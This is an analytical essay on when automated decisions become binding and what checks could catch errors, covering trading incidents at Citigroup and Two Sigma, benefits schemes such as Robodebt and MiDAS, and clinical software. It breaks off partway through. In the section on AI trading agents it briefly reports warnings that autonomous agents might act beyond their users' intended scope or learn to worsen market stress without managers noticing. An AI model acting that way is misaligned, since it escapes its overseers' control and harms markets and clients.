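At 08:56 a single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling through the list. One soft block should have given the value of any basket over $100 million, but it showed that the value was unavailable for lack of market data. A final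 confirmation box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The electronic trading system rejected more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest went to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
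| Automatic controls suspended orders during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Exchanges completed sales before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

At 09:07 the trader checked a risk screen, expecting a position of about $1 billion in one direction, and found a fast-growing position of $800 million in the other. The order was cancelled at 09:10:30, after several attempts. The sales, on exchanges in 13 countries, coincided with a brief fall of just over 4 per cent in an index of European shares outside the UK, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

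The team that usually watched such orders had scheduled leave and had passed its duties to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. It noticed that the market was falling, and it telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the warnings, emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

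The main failure was in the check, because London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013. A block at New York's level of $4 billion would have cancelled the entire basket. London did limit each share order within a basket to $2 billion, and Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million three days after the incident. The grant entitled the trader to hedge the client's trade, but nothing in the software limited the hedge to a sensible size.

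The stop partly worked, because automatic suspensions halted most of the orders that reached the algorithm and the trader cancelled what remained. The algorithm was also spreading its sales over the day, so when the trader cancelled, 42 orders worth $24.6 billion were still available to trade and had not been suspended. Had the trader chosen immediate execution, the losses in those 14 minutes could have been much larger.

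One of the automatic controls was out of date. It suspended sales of a share once the price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020 staff raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident, more than two years later. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more orders. The increase was reasonable when staff made it, but it stayed in force after the conditions that justified it had passed, much like an outdated grant of authority.

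The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. This resembles the gap at Knight, where one system had information that another needed. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, and it fined the firm £33.9 million. The FCA fined it another £27.8 million, bringing the total to about £61.6 million after discounts for settling.

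### Two Sigma and the models that changed after approval

The faulty orders at Knight and Citigroup were conspicuous, but a fault at Two Sigma, an American investment manager with more than $60 billion of client money, was much harder to see. The firm's funds traded according to computer models whose parameters staff could set. The models were not AI agents, and the person accused of misusing them was an employee.

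The SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm allegedly took four years to address model weaknesses that its own employees had noticed. Staff could change a model's parameters after the firm had approved the model and while it was guiding real trades. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of a whistleblower rule, and repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

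In September 2025 the SEC charged Jian Wu, who had developed models at the firm. The SEC's complaint, summarised in its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that he manipulated models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment also alleges that when the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu changed more parameters to hide it.

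The SEC dates the alleged manipulation from November 2021, well after employees had first identified the weakness. Some accounts exaggerate how long the tampering lasted. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the CFA Institute's website, says a researcher modified live models for nearly four years, which is roughly how long the firm left the weakness open.

The grant of authority failed first, because Two Sigma approved a model with specific parameters but let staff change them without new approval. The funds then traded on a model that nobody had agreed to use. Comparing the parameters in use with the approved ones before each day's trading could have caught this. The firm also failed to stop the models, which it kept running despite knowing of the weakness for years.

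A broker's pre-trade controls would have been little use, because an altered model can produce orders of normal size at normal prices. Article 5 of RTS 6 applies earlier, when the algorithm is changed. It requires a person designated by senior management to authorise any substantial update, and the firm to record who made and who approved each material change. These requirements would make an unauthorised change easier to trace, but they would not prevent one by someone who still had the technical means to make it, unless the firm also refused to run unapproved versions.

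### Evidence on AI agents that place trades

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much stronger for agents that help to design trades than for agents that place them. The clearest case of live use is AlphaGPT at Man Group, a large investment manager. According to the CFA Institute's post, the firm confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed the system, which generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data without step-by-step direction. All of this happens before any order exists. In Fama and Jensen's terms, AlphaGPT initiates decisions, and the post gives no example of it ratifying its own ideas or sending an order to a market.

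The same post opens with a portfolio that rebalances itself at 3:07 a.m. while every manager is asleep, and calls this "no longer hypothetical". Its other example is BlackRock's Aladdin platform, which runs risk analysis and rebalancing workflows across more than $21 trillion of assets. Fixed rules can also rebalance a portfolio, so the platform's size is not evidence that an AI agent is choosing the trades.

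Surveys suggest that full autonomy was rare when the period began. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a late 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which found that more than half of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but very few were fully autonomous. The survey covered financial firms generally, and it came too early to measure what firms did in 2025 or 2026.

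Better Markets cites a later survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 47 per cent of financial institutions were already testing AI agents. The figure may include institutions testing agents that answer customers' questions or draft reports, so it is not necessarily the share testing agents that trade. The agents being tested also may or may not have been able to commit real money.

The more alarming claims describe scenarios that have not happened, though they are reasonable to plan for. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that autonomous trading models might learn to profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely, without their managers intending it or noticing. Better Markets imagines companies' cash-management software withdrawing deposits from a bank within the same millisecond because the companies all rely on similar models.

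If an agent starts sending orders through a US broker, the market access rule's controls should still catch its cruder mistakes. The SEC's staff say the controls apply to all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them. A limit on price or total exposure works the same way however the agent arrived at its order. This conclusion is an inference from a rule written with pre-programmed trading in mind, and it holds only if the agent cannot bypass the broker's controls to reach the exchange.

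Such limits would be much weaker against an agent that stays within them while drifting from its mandate. The CFA Institute's post describes a portfolio that slowly builds too much exposure to one risk although no single trade breaches a limit. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, has also warned that agents may act beyond the scope their users intended. The closest precedent is Two Sigma, where each trade could look normal on its own and the fault was in the model behind the trades.

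According to the post, the design of an agent system matters more than any individual trade, so firms should approve limits and escalation rules as carefully as they approve an investment policy. This is sensible for a system that makes thousands of small choices a day, since no committee could review them all. But a firm approves a design at one time and relies on it later, when market conditions or the system itself may have changed. Citigroup's 15 per cent setting suited March 2020, and Knight's router had a working counter until 2005. An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has touched its settings, because it may respond to new market conditions in ways its designers did not test.

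The post cites a 2025 FCA review that found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing among algorithmic trading firms, which also gives some reason to doubt that firms are ready for this. The Citigroup trader eventually caught the error by comparing an expected position with the real one. An agent could make that comparison every second if a firm gave it the data and required the check. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, most models rarely consulted a status tool that was available to them, which suggests that the firm should build the comparison into the trading system rather than leave it to the agent.

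## Benefits processing, from eligibility rule to stopped payment

Benefits law in the United States often requires an agency to wait between deciding to cut someone's payment and cutting it, so that the person has a chance to show that the decision is wrong. A trading firm, by contrast, wants its last check as close to the trade as possible.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, is a useful case because its deadlines are precise. Federal regulations set the rules and state agencies run the programme. Suppose a household receives $400 a month. On 3 March the agency's computer compares its records with a federal database of wages and finds a job the household has not reported. A caseworker looks into the match and decides on 8 March to cut the payment to $250. The agency posts a notice on 10 March, and the cut is due on 1 April.

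| Stage | Who authorises it | What becomes binding | Who can undo it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | The conditions for receiving benefits | Congress, at any time |
| Coded rule | The state agency, which turns the law into software | Nothing in law, though every later calculation follows it | The agency, at any time |
| Data match | Senior officials who approve the matching agreement | Nothing; the match is a lead | The caseworker, before deciding |
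| Determination | The caseworker, for the agency | Nothing yet for the household | The agency, until the cut takes effect |
| Notice | The agency | The date of the cut and the deadline for keeping the old payment | The household can suspend the cut by asking for a hearing within the notice period, which is at least 10 days |
| Change in payment | The agency, under the notice | The lower payment | A hearing official, if the household appeals within 90 days |
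| Appeal | An official who took no part in the decision | A ruling that the agency must follow, due within 60 days of the request | A court, within the time state law allows |
| Recovery of debt | The agency | A debt to the federal government | A hearing official, if the household appeals within 90 days |

eCFR's *Notice of adverse action*, the current text of the rule, sets the 10-day minimum notice period. The notice must explain in plain language what the agency proposes, why, and how to get a hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a household that asks for a hearing within the notice period normally keeps its old payment until the hearing official decides, as long as its current eligibility period has not run out.

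If the household asks for a hearing on 18 March, the $400 continues and the agency has until 17 May to hold it and decide. This moves the binding moment from 1 April to the date of the hearing decision. But if the household loses in mid-May, it owes the extra $150 it received in each of April and May. eCFR's *Claims against households* (2019) classes an overpayment as a federal debt that the state must collect. For ordinary overpayments, the U.S. Code caps deductions from later payments at 10 per cent or $10 a month, whichever is greater, so the household would repay the $300 at $25 a month for a year. A household that doubts its chances may accept a wrongful cut to avoid the debt.

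A household that misses the notice period can still appeal, but unless it had a good reason for the delay, it receives $250 while it waits. eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits* requires the agency to repay any benefits it withheld through its own error.

The U.S. Code requires each federal agency that takes part in this kind of data match to have a Data Integrity Board, a group of senior officials who approve the written agreement and usually require evidence that the match will save money. The board approves the whole programme and never sees the household's file. Agencies must therefore verify what a match produces, and let the person contest it, before they reduce a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*. Some uses of matching are exempt.

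The length of notice also depends on how the agency learned the fact. If the household reports a new job in a signed letter, the notice can arrive as late as the reduced payment. The agency can skip individual notice for some changes that affect many households at once, but not for changes made through computer matches. This distinction is sensible because the household has never had a chance to correct the matched data.

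### The hearing that has to come first

In the 1960s a New York landlady told welfare officials, wrongly, that a tenant's husband was visiting every night, and the officials stopped the tenant's benefits. New York offered hearings only after a termination, and the woman waited four months for hers. Meanwhile she and her four children lost their apartment and moved in with her sister, who had nine children and was also on welfare. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the Michigan Law Review, reports that the woman's children lost weight and fell ill because she could not buy enough food.

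She joined the lawsuit that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). By then New York City had begun giving recipients seven days' notice before stopping aid. In that time a recipient could ask a senior official to review the file and could submit a written statement, but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, the aid stopped at once. State rules required a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12. New York conceded in court that it did not meet those deadlines.

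The judges held that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires a hearing before welfare ends. Their reason was about timing. Someone who loses welfare during a dispute may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the search for food and rent leaves little time to fight the agency. Back pay after a successful appeal cannot repair that. The hearing can be informal, but the recipient must be able to:

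- learn the reasons for the proposed cut in good time;
- speak to the person who will decide, and bring evidence;
- question the witnesses against them;
- bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one;
- get a decision, with reasons, from an impartial official who relies only on the law and the evidence at the hearing.

A delay alone would not satisfy this rule. New York City already had a seven-day delay, and the judges objected that the recipient could do too little in that time, not to its length as such.

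Justice Black, one of three dissenters, thought the Constitution contained no such rule. He noted that more than nine million Americans received public assistance, some of them through fraud. He objected that the government would now have to keep paying people its officials believed ineligible, many of whom could never repay the money. The majority accepted that the money would probably be lost but replied that the state could limit the loss by holding hearings promptly. An agency that finds the interval expensive can therefore hold the hearing sooner, but it cannot omit it.

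The rule does not cover every benefit. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before his hearing. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Hearing Not Required Before Cutting Off Disability Benefits* explains that the judges treated due process as flexible and found enough other safeguards against error. The judges also expected a wrongful stop to do less harm because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. An institution has to establish which rule governs each benefit before it designs software to stop the payments.

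### Robodebt and a power that never existed

Australia began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover more overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic and no AI agent. The government matched benefit records against annual tax records, and where they differed, it spread the person's income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. It then asked the person to explain the difference. If they could not produce old payslips, or did not reply, the government could base a debt on the averaged figure.

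Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, stops work, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over the year, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights on benefits. The system would treat A$13,000 as unreported income and calculate a debt, although the government had not overpaid the student.

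Australian law set benefits by what a person earned in each fortnight, so an annual average could not prove an overpayment. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's case. In May 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. When Justice Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

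Knight Capital's router kept trading after its customers' authority had run out. In the benefits scheme, by contrast, nobody ever had the authority to raise debts by averaging alone. Ministers and senior officials approved the scheme, and their approval stayed in place throughout, but it was invalid from the start because they could not approve something that Parliament had not allowed.

### MiDAS and the notices nobody saw

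Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system applied fixed rules, though researchers often describe it as AI. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, going back as far as six years, and could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire due in 10 days. If the claimant didn't answer, it could make a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It then sent a notice of the finding, which started a 30-day appeal period. Many of these messages went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Some claimants first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The agency could add a penalty of four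 times the overpayment, and one demand reached $187,000.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that MiDAS had helped to make up to August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 computer-only findings put the error rate at 93 per cent, a figure still quoted. On the later numbers, about 34,000 people were wrongly accused on computer findings alone. Findings involving staff were wrong much less often, though still nearly half the time. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the table does not show how much they helped.

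There were also fewer staff to ask. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) found that the agency let go about a third of its public-facing employees when it brought in the system. After the criticism, it had to create new jobs to oversee the software and its data.

A claimant had 10 days to answer and 30 to appeal, both longer than the seven days in New York. But those periods began when a message was sent, and the software treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, though often the message had gone to an old address. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for breaches of due process.

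### What the Dutch risk model did and did not decide

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later show what they paid for care. The tax office, which then ran the benefit, wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 of them as deliberate fraudsters. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 parents lost their benefits and had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that compensation will cost an estimated €14 billion.

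Software did only part of the damage, though popular accounts tend to blame an algorithm. A statistical risk model scored applications and sent some to officials for manual review, which affected who came under suspicion. The tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2020), though not all of that scrutiny came from the model. According to btw.media's summary of the official reports, the Dutch data protection authority found three separate problems: the office kept data on dual nationality, used nationality in the risk model, and used it again in manual searches for organised fraud. In December 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

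People made the decisions to stop payments. The best-documented example is the CAF 11 investigation into families linked to a suspected childcare intermediary. Officials stopped benefits for all 232 families before they had adequate evidence against each one. In 2017 the National Ombudsman accepted that the suspicion justified looking into individual families, but found that stopping benefits for the whole group was premature.

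A legal interpretation determined the size of the repayments. When a parent could prove most but not all of the childcare costs, the tax office often set the entitlement at zero and demanded the entire benefit back. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportionate outcomes. It admitted in 2021 that it should have changed its position earlier. Switching off the risk model would have spared some parents scrutiny, but officials could still have stopped payments to whole groups, and the courts would still have approved repayment in full.

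Dutch debt collectors did treat one signal as a decision. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, traces what happened to a checkbox labelled "1x1". The tax office ticked it by default for people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return, before anyone had assessed the case. The tick meant that somebody should look further, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been told something different and thought it marked proven fraud, so they refused those people a personal repayment plan. Unlike SCHUFA's lenders, who knew they were relying on a score, the debt collectors wrongly believed that a colleague had already decided the case.

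Enbergs and colleagues also describe a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on it, risk models flagged any new signal about them and passed it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the tax office also used the list to train and test those models. Suspicion therefore led to more scrutiny, which made another finding of fraud, correct or not, more likely. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

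Parents still struggle to use their rights. NL Times reports that in a September 2025 memo, the Benefits Agency said it would not hand over documents explaining why it had labelled parents as acting with intent or gross negligence. The agency acknowledged in the memo that the law requires it to provide them, cited "an internal working agreement" as its reason for refusing, and added that the practice would not survive an appeal. Parents can appeal against the label, but they have to do so without knowing what evidence the agency holds.

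### Which failures a later check could have caught

None of these systems was an AI agent, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. The cases do show that authority can fail in ways that have little to do with a permission expiring. In all three countries, a system that checked just before each action whether its approval was still in force would have found that it was, so a useful check has to test something other than whether the approval is current.

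| Kind of failure | Clearest example | What a check before the effect should look for | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant that was never valid | Robodebt | A law that lets an averaged income prove a debt | Yes, but once before launch would have been enough |
| A score that hardened into a decision | The Dutch "1x1" box | A finding of fraud by a named official | Yes, when the debt collectors refused a repayment plan |
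| An interval that people could not use | MiDAS | Evidence that the claimant had received the questionnaire | For those who never saw it, if the agency then held the finding back |

Robodebt is the hardest case for relying on checks at execution. The legal question had the same answer for every debt, so asking it 470,000 times would have added nothing to asking it once. Someone did ask it in 2014, and the scheme went ahead anyway. A factual check would have been more useful: requiring actual fortnightly earnings before raising a debt would have blocked the student's debt in the earlier example, even with the legal error still in place. But the scheme saved money by not collecting those figures, so its managers had little reason to add the requirement.

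The check for the Dutch checkbox would have been simple to add. The debt collection system needed to store who had found fraud, when, and on what evidence, and to offer a repayment plan if those fields were empty. The check could not have helped the 232 families in CAF 11, because named officials had decided to stop their payments. The officials lacked evidence about each family, but a field recording their approval would still have been filled in.

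For MiDAS, the check belongs at the end of the 10 days. The agency could have checked whether the claimant had opened the message, and sent a letter or telephoned if not. Some addresses would still have been wrong, and an agency that cannot reach someone has to decide whether to hold the finding back. Goldberg supports holding it back when the person depends on the money. Most MiDAS claimants had already stopped receiving benefits, so a delay would mainly have slowed Michigan's recovery of the money.

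AI agents could improve some of this by chasing a missing payslip or trying a second address at very little cost, and by asking claimants about gaps in their earnings before proposing a debt. But they could also make a weak suspicion look stronger. The Dutch debt collectors saw a ticked box. If they had seen a fluent explanation of why a parent was probably a fraudster, they might have been even less inclined to ask whether anyone had checked.

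### McGuinness on authority exercised at execution

*Execution‑Time Authority in AI‑Enabled Administration* (McGuinness, 2026) also uses the Dutch case as its main illustration. It argues that regulators lack the concepts to find where an automated system exercises public power, and proposes tracing authority through four layers. Authority originates in the purpose of a statute, an institution delegates it, designers embed reasoning in the software, and the system acts on a particular person. At each layer the authority can drift from what the legislature intended, and ordinary oversight may miss this because it examines the institution rather than the software's steps.

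McGuinness separates *delegation drift* from *performance drift*. The distinction is useful if delegation drift means that a system has come to exercise power nobody meant to give it, and performance drift means that it does its assigned job less well. On those definitions, the "1x1" box is a case of delegation drift, because it gained the power to deny repayment plans even though it may have worked exactly as its designers intended. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, since the box accurately recorded what it was supposed to.

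On this account, the Dutch system exceeded its statutory authority at execution. This is convincing for the checkbox and the unlawful use of nationality, but less so for the all-or-nothing repayments, which the highest administrative court approved for years. An official who compared those repayments with the law as the courts then read it would have found no drift. Robodebt also fits the model poorly, because its authority did not drift from a lawful starting point.

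McGuinness deposited the paper as a preprint in the open repositories SocArXiv and Zenodo, which does not amount to peer review. The paper offers a way to look for authority and illustrates it with one case, so an agency could use the four layers as a checklist but should not treat them as a tested method.

### AI and refusals of health cover

US public health insurance programs are starting to use AI in decisions about which treatments to pay for. In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, announced a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS scheduled it to run from January 2026 to December 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

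The pilot covers a few services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies use AI to help check whether a treatment meets Medicare's existing rules. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. Under the terms CMS announced, software may support an approval, but only an appropriately licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet the rules. CMS can amend a pilot while it runs, so a hospital should work from the current operating guide.

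A refusal before treatment is not a final refusal to pay, and the doctor can correct and resubmit the request as often as necessary. The formal right of appeal arises only if the doctor treats the patient anyway, submits a claim and Medicare rejects it. The decision therefore becomes legally binding when the claim is rejected, but it may be binding in practice much earlier, because few patients will go ahead with an operation when the first refusal suggests they could have to pay for it themselves.

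Private insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans, the alternative to traditional Medicare, work under a similar rule. Before such a plan refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. CMS told these insurers in 2024 that they may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. California went further for the health plans it regulates, where since January 2025 only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

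These rules guard against findings made without human review, as MiDAS's were. They offer less protection against a clinician who signs whatever the software suggests, and critics accuse some private insurers of having doctors approve refusals in seconds. CMS's payment terms for the pilot add to that worry because the companies receive a share of the spending they avert. CMS says it will audit them and adjust their pay for the quality of their decisions. Goldberg required an impartial decision-maker, and the New York officials in that case were not paid according to how many families they removed from welfare.

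A SNAP household that appeals in time keeps its $400 while it waits, so delay costs the agency money and gives it a reason to hurry. But a patient who requests a nerve stimulator has no existing benefit to continue, and stays in pain until the review ends.

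## Clinical decision support, from recommendation to treatment

Even after an insurer agrees to pay for a medicine, several people have to act before the patient takes it. Suppose a hospital patient's systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two figures) is 172 at 08:00. *Clinical decision support* (software that informs or advises clinicians) is linked to the patient's record. It compares the reading with the hospital's guideline and recommends lisinopril, a tablet that lowers blood pressure. A doctor signs the order at 08:30, a pharmacist checks it at 09:15, and the pharmacy sends the tablet to the ward at 10:00 for a nurse to give at 14:00.

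| Stage | Who authorises it | What becomes binding | Who can undo it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The hospital, which lets the software read the record | Nothing | Staff can correct a wrong reading at any time, but must also find any order based on it |
| Recommendation | The hospital, which chose the software and its guideline | Nothing | The doctor, by rejecting or changing it before signing |
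| Signature | The doctor, under a professional licence | The order, on which the pharmacist and nurse may now act | The doctor, until the nurse gives the dose |
| Pharmacist's check | The pharmacist, under a separate licence | Release of the drug for this patient | The pharmacist, until the drug leaves the pharmacy |
| Dispensing | The pharmacy | The ward holds the drug for this patient | Ward staff, by returning it before the dose is due |
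| Administration | The nurse, under the doctor's order | The drug's effect on the body | Nobody. Staff can only treat the effects |

A doctor's order for lisinopril, which lowers blood pressure, takes legal effect when the doctor signs it at 08:30 and physical effect when the patient swallows the tablet at 14:00. If the patient starts to bleed internally at 13:40 and systolic blood pressure falls to 88 mmHg, the drug could push it dangerously lower. The order is still valid, so a check of the doctor's authority alone would let the dose through. A nurse who scans the patient's wristband and the packet will also find the right drug, dose and patient, and only a new blood pressure reading would reveal the problem.

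Outside hospital, no nurse takes that reading. A pharmacist may hand over 90 tablets at once, and the patient takes the last of them about three months after the doctor signed. The doctor can cancel any refills the pharmacy has not yet dispensed, but somebody has to contact the patient to stop them taking the tablets they already have.

### When advice becomes a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that exclusion, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) confirms that the revision of 6 January replaced the version of 2022. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets four conditions:

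- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one, rather than to a patient;
- it enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

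The lisinopril software could meet the fourth condition by showing the doctor the reading, the relevant passage of the guideline and any recent result it took into account. If it displayed only "give lisinopril", or a risk score with no explanation, the doctor could accept or refuse the advice but could not examine its basis.

Urgency limits the time a doctor has to review a recommendation. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, developers should expect device regulation if their software issues time-critical directives, interprets signals or images, or hides its logic. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) gives examples from the guidance. Drug interaction checks and standard order sets can fall outside device regulation, while software that detects sepsis or a stroke from real-time data does not. A doctor with two minutes to act on a sepsis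 warning has little choice but to trust it. Requiring a longer review would not solve this, because human review can itself delay urgent care (Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025).

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now refrain from enforcing the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable, because adding bad options would not help a doctor. But a doctor who sees one option can only sign it or start again, which brings the recommendation closer to being the decision.

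The FDA's statutory test depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do, whereas the Court of Justice's reasoning about SCHUFA depended on how heavily lenders relied on the score in practice. Software that lets doctors check its reasoning could therefore remain outside device regulation even if a hospital finds that they hardly ever do. The FDA does not review non-device software before hospitals adopt it. Its guidance is non-binding, and the agency can revise it again.

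### Alerts that clinicians override

Much decision support consists of warnings. Suppose the doctor sees an alert that the patient also takes a potassium supplement, which can be dangerous with lisinopril because both raise potassium in the blood. The doctor may sign anyway, knowing that yesterday's potassium was normal and that a repeat test is booked for the next morning. That override is sound, but it depends on somebody reading the repeat test.

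Prescribers often override medication alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed American teaching hospital. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 73 per cent of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60 per cent of the overrides appropriate. In an earlier outpatient study, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts, and judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The alerts in both studies came from conventional decision support, not AI agents, and the figures are too old to describe what hospitals use in 2026.

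Averages hide large differences between kinds of alert. In the outpatient study, 92 per cent of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate, compared with 12 per cent for warnings about kidney function. A likely reason is that allergy records fill up with old entries, such as mild nausea after an antibiotic that the patient may since have taken safely. A kidney warning usually depends on a laboratory result that can change within days. Prescribers were therefore least often right to override the kind of warning most likely to contain new information about the patient.

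Bad overrides can do harm. Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. A hospital that judged its doctors by how often they overrode alerts would discourage the good overrides along with the bad. (Clinicians also make the opposite error of accepting wrong advice, which bears on how to design human approval.)

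### One prescription and thousands of insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes, and a control program uses the readings to increase, reduce or suspend the flow from an insulin pump. Most systems still rely on the wearer to announce meals. A clinician prescribes the system and helps set it up, but nobody then signs off on individual doses. With a reading every five minutes, the program can adjust the insulin 288 times a day.

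These programs are clearly medical devices, because they analyse a sensor's signal and act on it without waiting for a professional. They regulate only one quantity, so they are not AI agents.

Good trial evidence supports closed-loop insulin systems. Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 168 people to either an automated system or a pump and sensor without the automation. Over six months, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the automated system and remained at 59 per cent in the other group.

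The program may deliver a dose under an authorisation granted a year earlier, but it usually calculates that dose from a glucose reading only minutes old, which makes the length of the authorisation less worrying. The program also has to track the insulin it has already delivered, which keeps working for several hours. Without that record, it would keep adding insulin while glucose was still high, much as Knight Capital's router kept buying shares after its counter stopped working.

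The program's assumptions about things it does not measure can still go out of date. For example, a course of steroids or a large weight loss changes how much insulin a person needs. Pressure on the sensor during sleep can also produce a falsely low reading. The wearer can switch off the automation or stop the pump at any time, but cannot remove insulin already under the skin and may have to eat sugar to counter it.

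### Utah's renewal pilot

In Utah, an AI system can decide whether a patient should continue taking a drug. The state announced the pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

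The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system matches the name and reads the drug and dose from the photograph.
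3. It searches for a newer prescription in the records of Surescripts, a company that runs a national prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

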